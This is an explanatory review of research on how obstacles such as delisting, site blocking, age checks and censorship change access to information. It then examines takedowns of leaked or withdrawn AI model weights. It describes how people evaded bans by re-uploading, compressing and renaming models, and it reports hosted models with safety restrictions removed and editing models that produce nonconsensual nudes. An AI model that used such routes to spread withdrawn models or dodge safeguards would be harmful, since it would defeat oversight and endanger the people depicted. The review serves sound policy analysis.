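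The timing makes it harder to say what caused the fall. Searches began falling in July, when the prime minister's demand made international headlines, about four months before the companies announced their measures. In the introduction, Steel dates the measures to mid-2013, so they may have started before the announcement. But publicity and fear of arrest could also have discouraged people from searching.

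Even if the companies' measures caused the fall, the study cannot separate their effects. Deindexing removes the material from an index, which goes further than delisting. Filtering makes the remaining material harder to find, and a warning adds a perceived risk without hiding anything. Steel also could not tell whether people stopped looking for the material or moved to peer-to-peer networks or the dark web. They may have adopted new code words too, since about a fifth of the most popular terms changed between 2009 and 2014.

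Steel later studied Google's warning more closely with a team that included several Google employees. The original warning appeared above the search results and mainly told people how to report abuse material. In February 2025, Google introduced a new version in several countries. It described the consequences of looking for the material and linked to confidential help.

*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people who searched for this material did so again in the same session. The study used difference-in-differences on about 1.07 million sessions to compare nine countries where Google showed a new warning with five European countries where it never showed a warning. The new warning reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points.

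The figure measures the effect of replacing an old warning with a new one. People in the nine countries had already been seeing a warning, so it does not measure the effect of having a warning compared with having none. The five countries without warnings served only to show how searches would have changed anyway. Google filtered the results in both groups throughout, so the study did not test the effect of making the material harder to find.

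The researchers had only three weeks of data from before the change, even less than the Wikipedia study had. When they compared only European countries with one another, the reduction was 5.6 percentage points. The effect weakened in the fifth and sixth weeks, probably because the arrest of a former Danish politician led many people in Denmark to make searches that Google's software mistook for attempts to find the material.

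The largest uncertainty is what people did next, because Umbach and colleagues followed each person for only one session. They point out that someone who left Google and opened Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity and location, would look the same in the data as someone who gave up. People clicked on one of the links offering help in only 0.73% of sessions.

### Searches, clicks, visits and final use

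These studies measured four different outcomes, and an obstacle can change one of them without changing the others.

| Outcome | What it would mean for a delisted article | Where it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | How often people look up the person's name | Steel; Umbach and colleagues |
| Clicks | How often they follow the link from the results | Agarwal and Sen |
| Visits | How often people reach the article by any route | In part by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan and by Google, which counted only visits from search |
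| Final use | What readers do with the information | Sivan and colleagues, from what participants reported |

Someone who reads a fact from Wikipedia in an AI Overview has used the information without visiting the site, so a 5% fall in visits does not mean that people learned 5% less. A fall in Google searches does not necessarily mean less use either, because a person who stops searching there may have found a more reliable source elsewhere.

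Delisting should barely change the number of searches for a name, since most searchers don't know that anything is missing. Suppose 100 people a month search for a man's name on Google. Twenty of them click on an article about his old conviction, and ten other people reach it by other routes. After Google delists the article, all 100 still search for his name but no longer see the link. If five of the 20 find the article on Bing instead, total visits fall from 30 to 15. But if those five are the only ones of the 20 who were checking his job applications, he may lose just as many jobs as before.

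## Who gets past the obstacle, and where do the others go?

Someone who meets an obstacle can give up, get past it to the same material (circumvention), or move to another source or service (displacement). Studies of search engines rarely separate these responses, because researchers usually can't see what people do after they leave the results.

Research on blocked websites can follow people further. In some studies, software on people's own devices recorded where they went before and after a site became unavailable. Blocking is also a stronger obstacle than delisting, because a blocked site does not open even for people who used to visit it every day.

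### Blocking one pirate site or many

In 2012 British courts ordered six internet service providers, which together served 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay. It was then the country's most popular pirate site, with a reported 3.7 million users. The courts ordered the same providers to block 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The orders left pirated films online, and customers could still reach them through other pirate sites, copies of the blocked sites at new addresses, or a VPN.

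*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used the three rounds of blocking to test whether the number of blocked sites matters. The data were counts of visits to pirate sites, VPN services and paid streaming services such as Netflix, supplied by a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people, but for the earlier rounds the company released only averages for ten groups of users.

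Almost everyone in the country faced the blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they used a version of difference-in-differences that compared people by how often they had used the sites beforehand. The block should have changed the habits of someone who had visited a blocked site 50 times a month more than those of someone who had visited it once.

| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
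|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | The Pirate Bay | 19 | 53 |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming services | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7 to 12% |
| Visits to pirate sites still open | Up at torrent sites | Down at file-storage sites, no fall at torrent sites | Down |
| Visits to VPN services | Up | Up | No clear change |

Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80 to 95% each time. But after The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, its users went to other torrent sites more often, and some turned to VPNs. Paid viewing rose only after the courts blocked many sites at once.

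Even then, the increase was small. In 2014, affected people averaged about one extra visit to a streaming service every four to six months. Affected people who had not been using a paid service became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start.

The 122 heaviest users kept pirating after the block. In 2014, they had averaged about 85 visits a month to the 53 sites and 179 to other pirate sites. After the block, they still made about 78 visits a month to pirate sites and three to paid services. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for a few months of unusually heavy use tend to use less later. Visits to the sites that stayed open were also already falling among heavy users before the block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much the block reduced those visits.

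The researchers attribute the different results to the number of sites blocked. If one site is blocked, most of its users already know another. If 19 are blocked, many users have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how to use it and risk downloading malicious software, so a Netflix subscription may seem easier.

The 2013 results make fear of the authorities a less likely explanation for the drop in piracy. Visits fell at sites that stored pirated films but not at torrent sites, although frightened users should have avoided both. Several of the blocked sites had listed links to the stored films, so losing those sites made the films harder to find without affecting torrents.

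The comparison between years is weaker than the comparisons within each year. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, so someone who lost The Pirate Bay that May had a less familiar legal alternative than someone who lost a site in 2013. The better results in later years may partly reflect the growth of legal streaming. Danaher and colleagues followed people for only three months after each block, and some may have found new pirate sites later. As with the experiment by Sivan and colleagues, the research centre behind the study received funding from the film industry.

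Earlier research reviewed by Danaher and colleagues suggests that removing files is more effective than blocking one route to them. When the authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5%. The German site Kino.to mainly linked to films stored elsewhere. After it closed, new link sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase.

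### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, for example by checking a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by closing to everyone in nearly all of those states. Its biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured the effect by comparing states where Pornhub had just closed with states where it had not, using browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. The records include each device's usual location, so someone in Texas who uses a VPN to appear elsewhere still counts as being in Texas. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had been spending on the 25 most popular sites.

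| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Continued on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

Half of the time was already going to sites that did not change, so it was unaffected. Of the other 50 hours, people kept up 30 by getting around the obstacle and moved ten to other sites. Only about a fifth of the affected time ended, at least on the sites in the study.

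Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on Pornhub after it closed, which fell by only 54%. Some of the remaining time may instead have come from people who only saw the closure notice, or who lived in a different state from the one on record. But time on Pornhub did not keep falling in later weeks, which it probably would have if people were opening the site by mistake. The result also held when they left out areas with many residents on both sides of a state border.

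British pirates had circumvented blocks much less. In that study, visits to blocked sites fell by at least 80%, even though the tracking software also recorded visits made through VPNs. This may be because pirates could get the same film from another site, while regular Pornhub users may have wanted particular videos or features. VPNs may also have become more familiar by 2023. Neither study tested these explanations.

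Search data show the same responses, but are less useful for measuring their size. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) found that three months after the laws passed, Google searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main site that did not comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Each percentage has a different starting point, so we cannot subtract the rises from the fall. Google also judges location by internet address, so a Texan using a VPN may disappear from the Texas figures without having stopped visiting these sites.

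A 2025 analysis by the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that searches for VPNs stayed high for about 20 weeks, while searches for free pornography showed no sign of returning to normal. People may have kept using VPNs after searches for them fell, because someone who has installed one doesn't need to search for it again.

Britain's age checks, introduced in 2025, may have had a similar effect. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025), which strongly opposes such laws, cites a Washington Post analysis of 90 sites as evidence that users moved to sites without checks. Critics worry that these sites are less safe. In the United States, Brown and colleagues saw no meaningful shift to sites outside the 25 most popular, probably because two of the three largest stayed open.

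The laws aim to protect children, but the American browsing data cover only adults. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. If teenagers resemble young adults, the laws may affect them less than they affect older people. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean children gave up more. The exact split may not apply to everyone, because the data also miss private browsing and come mostly from computers, while most people watch pornography on phones.

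### How much people want the material

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including Google, Facebook and The New York Times. People can get past it with a VPN, which in 2015 cost between nothing and $25 a month. Few people used one, which could mean that even a small cost deterred them or that few wanted to visit the blocked sites.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested this by removing nearly all the expense and effort. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool. They then offered a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools, which took less than a minute to set up.

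Only 55% of students who received the free subscription alone activated it, despite repeated reminders. Chen and Yang also gave some students a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week. Missing or distrusting the offer therefore does not seem to explain the low figure for the circumvention tool.

Students who actively used the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, roughly half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news sites. Most avoided political news even when it was free and one click away, so removing an obstacle has little effect on people who don't want the material behind it.

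But what people want can change. Chen and Yang sent some students newsletters about blocked sites to encourage them to read foreign news, but these had little effect. They then offered $2.50 for a correct set of answers to quizzes that could be answered from the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Among students who had activated the tool, reading rose to 5.6 minutes a week. Students kept reading the site after the payments stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news eventually paid to keep their access.

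These students seem to have undervalued foreign news until they tried it. An obstacle may therefore work better if it is in place before people have used the material, because those who already rely on it know what they would be giving up.

The experiment is less informative about the people who wanted access most, because Chen and Yang had to exclude students who already had it. These students made up 22% of the participants at the more prestigious university. They came from richer and more politically connected families than the others, and had already made an effort to get access that their classmates would not make even when access was free.

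Some information also spread to students who never got past the firewall. If a student who regularly read foreign news knew about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. But Chen and Yang estimated that this spread was too weak to inform most students.

### Obstacles people notice

The political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes friction from fear. Fear is the threat of punishment for reading or saying something, and it works only if people know about the threat. By friction she means extra time, money or inconvenience, a narrower sense than the one that includes risk. In *Censored* (2018), she compares it to a tax on information. She explained in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction can steer people elsewhere without their realising that censorship is responsible.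 If a page loads slowly, for example, a reader may blame the connection and open another site.

Added friction can keep out a large share of potential users. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used location-tagged posts to estimate that about 0.026% of internet users in mainland China, where the firewall blocked the site, posted on Twitter each day in 2014. In Hong Kong, where the site was open, the share was about 1.7%, 65 times as high. Mainland China and Hong Kong differ in other ways, but they had similar alternatives to Twitter, so the firewall is a likely reason for much of the gap.

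A sudden block had a different result. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. The number of people in Hobbs and Roberts's sample who posted on Instagram each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. About 53% were therefore still getting through, which required a VPN or a similar tool.

Many of the users who got past China's block on Instagram seem to have acquired a VPN the day it began. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, members of one online forum were at one point posting several new VPN guides every minute. The users who stayed on Instagram tended to have received more likes and comments before the block, so they had more to lose.

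Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". Millions of people got a VPN to keep looking at photographs on Instagram, and the same VPN gave them access to every other website the government had blocked. New VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, read banned political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists. This was not a Streisand effect, because the block still roughly halved posting on Instagram.

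The estimate of millions is rough, because Hobbs and Roberts had to infer the total from a small sample of posts with location tags. The 53% may also be too high for Instagram users in general, because people who post photographs probably value the site more than people who only look at them.

Hobbs and Roberts argue that gateway effects are most likely when censorship is sudden and blunt. The Instagram case fits, but it doesn't show how much suddenness alone mattered, because the block was also obvious and affected a site that people used every day and could not easily replace. China blocked Twitter in 2009, before many people there had grown used to it, and few ever got a VPN to reach it.

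Noticing a block can also make the material more attractive. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and Yang reported that some students realised in April 2016 that the government had blocked The Economist, and then spent significantly more time reading it. They already had a way past the firewall, so the block didn't make the magazine harder for them to read, and it may have signalled that the magazine contained something worth reading.

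Demand can also rise without a new obstacle. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that the pandemic led more people to get around existing censorship. An obstacle that keeps most people out in normal times may therefore fail during a crisis, when they have more reason to look for information.

A delisting is much harder to notice than the Instagram block, and hardly any of the people it affects had regularly read the page. Removing a file that thousands of people already use would be easier to notice.

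### A simple model of who gives up

These results fit the rule that people give up when the easiest remaining route is more trouble than the material is worth to them. The numbers in the following examples are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone is willing to spend 20 minutes looking for a film. They have four ways to get it:

- a pirate site they normally use, which takes 1 minute
- another pirate site they know, which takes 3 minutes
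- an unfamiliar pirate site, which takes 25 minutes to find and learn
- a VPN, which takes 40 minutes to choose and set up

The person carries on when blocking the usual site raises the time needed from 1 minute to 3, but gives up when blocking both familiar sites raises it to 25 minutes. Someone willing to spend an hour would carry on in either case.

In general, if the easiest route takes effort *c₁* and the next easiest takes *c₂*, closing the easiest stops only people willing to spend at least *c₁* but less than *c₂* to get the material. This is one explanation for why blocking The Pirate Bay alone achieved so little, and why closing Pornhub had a limited effect while its rivals stayed open.

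Whether people get past an obstacle depends on how difficult it seems to them. Someone who has never heard of VPNs won't look for a free one, and people who don't suspect that Google has delisted a link have no reason to try Bing. This may also help explain why Steel found no matching rise in searches on Yandex.

The effort required and the value of the material can also change after the obstacle appears. Setting up a VPN takes 40 minutes in the example, but reaching the next blocked site then takes almost no time, which is the gateway effect. A conspicuous block may increase the value of the material, as it seems to have done for readers of The Economist. Good substitutes lower that value, because a person who can watch a similar film legally has less reason to spend even 20 minutes looking for a pirated one.

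The rule also leaves out habit and mistakes. People do not work out how hard each route would be, and some give up on things they would have found in another minute. The rule is much more useful for predicting which people an obstacle will stop than how many.

### Cumulative and threshold harm

Because an obstacle mainly stops people who care least, its effect on harm can be very different from its effect on use. Suppose 100,000 people want some harmful information, of whom 99,900 are casual seekers and 100 are determined. Friction stops 90% of the casual seekers and 5% of the determined ones.

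| | Before | Stopped | Still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual seekers | 99,900 | 89,910 | 9,990 |
| Determined seekers | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 100,000 | 89,915 | 10,085 |

Total use falls by about 90%. Whether harm falls by as much depends on who causes it.

Cumulative harm grows with the number of people who use the information. If every user causes the same small amount of harm, a 90% fall in use removes 90% of the harm. Lost film sales are roughly cumulative, and so is the embarrassment of an old debt notice, since it is worse for a thousand acquaintances to read it than for ten.

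Threshold harm is severe harm that one capable user can cause alone. Suppose a directory lists the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. Delisting the page may keep hundreds of curious people from seeing it, but it fails in its most important purpose if the former partner still finds the page.

To see how friction affects threshold harm in the larger example, suppose that casual seekers could never cause a disaster, while each determined seeker who gets through has an independent 1% chance of causing one. The chance that none of the 100 does so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 36.6%. The chance of at least one disaster is the remainder:

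- before friction: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%
- after friction: 1 − 0.99⁹⁵ = 61.5%

The obstacle that cuts use by 90% lowers the risk of a disaster by only about two percentage points. Stopping all the casual seekers would not change that risk, so to halve it, the obstacle would have to stop 62 of the 100 determined seekers.

Friction would not be much more effective if each person were less likely to cause a disaster. If each determined seeker had only a 0.01% chance of causing one, friction would reduce the overall risk from about 1.00% to 0.95%, which is still a reduction of only a twentieth.

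The assumption that casual seekers are harmless matters more. If each of them had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, together they would be about as dangerous as the determined group. Friction would then lower the chance of at least one disaster from 86.5% to 65.2%, because it would stop most of the casual seekers, who would account for about half of the danger.

The benefit therefore depends on how danger is spread among the people who want the information. Clicks and visits, the usual measures of friction, count a bored teenager and a skilled attacker equally. Evidence from China gives some reason to expect that the people who get through are unusual. According to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*, Roberts found that those who evade the firewall tend to be wealthier, better educated and more interested in politics. Most of them are presumably harmless, but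 skill and motivation would also help a dangerous person get through.

A determined person may spend weeks getting hold of dangerous information and then be unable to use it, while a capable person with only a passing interest may give up after a few minutes. If capable people often give up, friction will prevent more threshold harm than the example suggests. The model also measures only whether people get through, not how long it takes them, and a delay could matter if it leaves time to catch them or protect their targets.

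## What happened when hosts took down leaked or withdrawn model weights?

Since 2023, developers and hosting platforms have removed several well-known sets of model weights from public download pages. Each time, copies remained available elsewhere, in one case for nearly two years. It is much less clear whether use of the models fell, because almost nobody counted users before and after the removals.

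Some companies also made only a limited effort to remove their models. Meta asked hosting platforms to delete other people's copies of its LLaMA models, but Microsoft and Runway seem to have deleted only their own copies of the models they withdrew. Mistral let a leaked model stay up.

### Two leaks: LLaMA and miqu

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the files for all four models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers.

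Users soon put copies on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Hugging Face, a hosting platform for AI models. Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These requests could get copies removed from the two platforms, but no company controls the computers of everyone sharing the files through BitTorrent. Nobody seems to have published a count of the downloads or of the copies the platforms deleted.

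*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (Vincent, 2023) described a dispute between people who feared the leak would cause harm and others who thought wider access would make AI safer. The leak mattered less after July 2023, when Meta published Llama 2, a stronger successor that almost anyone could download and use commercially. Most people then had little reason to look for the leaked files, so a later fall in the files' use would not show that the takedown requests had worked.

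In January 2024 another language model, "miqu", appeared online without a named developer. Some users suspected that the French company Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to make the files smaller, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its source.

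Miqu was worth having because, in early tests by users, it mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model whose weights Mistral had published, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral had built Miqu on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had given away.

Mensch commented *Might consider attribution* on the model's Hugging Face page, asking the uploader for credit, and does not seem to have demanded a takedown. Another user reported the page to Hugging Face in a thread headed *Ethical issue(s)*. Someone replied that nobody could undo the leak and that keeping the model up was a statement in favour of open access. The page was still online in December 2024, eleven months after the leak. Miqu shows how long a leaked model can stay on a major platform when its developer tolerates it, but not what would have happened if Mistral had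 asked Hugging Face to delete it.

### Two withdrawn releases: WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In mid-April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published the language model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours. They said they had accidentally missed the toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces abusive or other harmful text. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to The Information, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

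404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that within a few hours, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment and does not appear to have asked anyone to remove these copies. It would have had a weak legal case, because the researchers had published two versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files and does not allow the publisher to withdraw that permission later.

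People could also use WizardLM-2 without finding a copy to download. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had put it on its service under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI wrote in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI then ran its own toxicity test.

The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 is weak evidence of how well a company can recall a dangerous model. Microsoft withdrew it because nobody had tested it for toxicity, which gave other hosts little reason to think it was unusually harmful. Within days, Mistral also published a close substitute, its own refined version of the model that Microsoft's researchers had used to build WizardLM-2.

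Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, had been public for much longer. Runway published it on Hugging Face in October 2022, and a takedown request followed almost at once. The dispute was over whether Runway or Stability AI, which had funded the work, held the rights to the model. In a public thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face said it was waiting for a formal legal request. It labelled the rights as potentially disputed and reserved the option of disabling the page, but the model stayed up.

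A more serious objection came in December 2023, when Stanford researchers reported that LAION, a collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to child sexual abuse material. They described an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. One of them, David Thiel, later called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

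Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway did not cite child safety as its reason, although IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised that possibility. There is no sign that Runway asked others to delete their copies, which the model's licence allowed them to share.

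The removal of Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 page caused users little trouble. One user, aki0327, reached an error page and asked Hugging Face to restore access, and the first reply pointed to another page with the same files (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). A month after the removal, CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed a two-line fix for another project whose sample code relied on Runway's page (*Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*).

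In November 2025, almost 15 months after the removal, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for a user-uploaded copy. That figure covers only the previous month, and it can count the same person more than once because people can download a model repeatedly and some software does so automatically. Another user's archival copy was still on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was several generations old by then, but other people's work depended on it. Many image models are adapters, small files of extra weights that change a larger model's output and can run only with that model or a close relative. Someone with a collection of adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a reason to keep using it even though newer models make better pictures.

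Microsoft may have provided a more recent example in July 2026, when it took down three image models and users began sharing other sources for them, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. The report comes from an obscure website and does not explain why Microsoft removed the models.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, removed far more models in 2025. Many of its adapters imitated a particular person, usually a female celebrity, and people used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified more than 34,000 models of identifiable people, the great majority of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them about 15 million times since the platform launched in November 2022.

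In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. It cited new laws and pressure from card payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Data that Wagner and Cetinic collected for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) later showed that the site had deleted at least 50,000 of these models.

Users had time to save the models. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before it deleted them, and others had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when the company first said it would have to change its rules. They shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July a journalist had found more than 5,000 of the banned models there. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to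 make deepfake porn* noted that Hugging Face was still hosting them the week after that report.

The new pages had generic names such as "Test model", apparently to hide their purpose. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find the model, but the archivists ran a separate index that linked each deleted model to its new copy. As with delisting, the files were still available to people who knew where else to look, though probably not to a casual visitor.

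The journalist found about one re-uploaded model for every ten that Civitai had deleted. Both counts are minimums, and the search covered only Hugging Face copies listed in the index. The other 45,000 models may have been on different sites or on people's own computers. But if many were no longer public, the ban considerably reduced the choice of models, though it did not remove those people cared enough to save.

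Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, provide the best evidence of how many banned models were available a year later. They collected 23,947 listings from eight platforms for image models advertised for uses that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. About three-quarters were for sexual images, and only 935 were for imitating real people. One platform was an archive site that gathers models from other platforms and publishes no content policy. In May 2026, 997 of the 8,318 listings collected from it were for models that the archive still made available after Civitai had removed them.

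That is 12% of the archive's listings in the study. The share of banned models that survived could be much higher or lower, because the researchers did not have a full list of what Civitai had deleted.

Much of the archive depended on a small number of people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face pages belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of these pages had a missing or empty description, so moderators and other users had little indication of what the files were for. Hugging Face would find it easier to remove these files than files spread among thousands of people, but only if it knew which accounts to check.

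The archive also grew before the ban on real people. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and a large batch of its models appeared on the archive the next day. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules may have influenced which platform developers chose. It seems at least as likely that the archive's operators or supporters copied the models in bulk, because all the archive's listings in the study came from other platforms and so many appeared on one day. Developers do not seem to have left Civitai, since they added 451 of the models in the study to it in April and 446 in May.

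People who lost a banned model could also switch to a different kind of tool. In July 2026 AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing models it had tested on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without any attempt to defeat their safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). An editing model works on whatever photograph the user supplies, so nobody has to train an adapter on the victim first. Deleting every banned adapter would not stop people from switching to these models.

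Hugging Face's 2026 removal of a model marketed for cyberattacks had the same weakness. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the platform was hosting more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safety restrictions had been removed, and that many were still there in November. These models vary in ability, but an attacker who lost access to one could have tried many others.

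### Leaks and thefts in 2025 and 2026

There is no publicly known case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone leaking or stealing the weights of a leading company's most capable model. It could still have happened, because a thief who wanted to use the weights in secret would have no reason to publish them, and the developer might not notice the theft or might decide not to disclose it.

In the closest known case, intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, in October 2026. They reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" here means passwords and access keys. The incomplete models were unfinished weights, according to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the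 company's notice.

The intruders may not have been looking for weights. Investigators attributed the first breach to a criminal group that wanted money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider series in which criminals steal and resell access to AI models, leaving the victim to pay for the computing. Nobody appears to have published the unfinished weights, so the case does not show whether hosting platforms could contain them.

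News reports in April 2026 also used the word "leak" to describe how a group of users had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, reportedly by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). There is no indication that the group copied the model's weights. A developer can end this kind of unauthorised access by closing the route into its systems, but Meta had no way to switch off a copy of LLaMA on someone else's computer.

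### Why copies outlast a takedown

A takedown removes a weights file from one page, but anyone who has a copy can upload it again, and the copy works as well as the original. The developer must then find the next copy and persuade another host to delete it.

Suppose 20 people upload the same model, and the developer has an independent 90% chance of getting each copy removed. The chance of removing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one copy survives about 88% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a platform that decides to ban a model may delete every copy it can find.

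Peer-to-peer sharing doesn't need a host. A file shared through BitTorrent remains available as long as one person with a complete copy stays connected. If everyone disconnects, sharing can resume when someone who kept the file comes back. Downloads may become slow when few people are sharing, so getting the file can become much less convenient long before it disappears.

Compression makes copies easier to store and harder to recognise. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format. Quantising it to half a byte per weight reduces this to roughly 33 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The compressed file no longer matches the original byte for byte, so a host that looks only for identical files will miss it.

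People can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, or merge it with another model. The result has different weights but may keep most of the original's abilities. Miqu was a descendant of Llama 2, and WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Anyone who wants to recall a popular model has to decide which of its descendants count as the same model.

As Wagner and Cetinic point out, Civitai's ban also did not affect copies that people had already saved or shared privately. Anyone with such a copy can repost it for others to download.

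Some companies also run models for their customers, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2. Wang and colleagues found that two such companies offered 3,930 of the models in their study. Customers of these services need neither the weights nor suitable hardware, so removing a download page may not affect them. But the company running a model can withdraw it from all its customers at once. The companies do not publish usage figures for individual models, so it is unclear how many people rely on each one.

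### Did fewer people use the models?

The cases leave little doubt that models often stay available after hosts remove them. They don't show how far use fell, because none has download figures from every source before and after the removal.

| Case | Latest date with evidence of copies online | Count after the leak or removal | Count before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | March 2023 | None published | Not comparable, because access was restricted |
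| Miqu | December 2024 | None published | Not comparable, because only some customers had it |
| WizardLM-2 | April 2024 | "Several" people re-uploaded it | None, because it was public for only hours |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | July 2026 | 2.36 million downloads a month for one copy | No matching monthly count |
| Civitai's banned models | May 2026 | More than 5,000 re-uploaded models of real people; 997 banned models of all kinds on one archive | About 15 million downloads of models of real people in two and a half years |

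The early dates for LLaMA and WizardLM-2 are the dates of the news reports, and copies probably stayed online much longer. The Civitai figures can't show a change in use either. The figure from before the ban is for downloads, while the later ones are for models, and five thousand re-uploaded models could have had millions of users or almost none.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after study. It examines two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured weekly activity on three other forums from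 November 2024 to September 2025.

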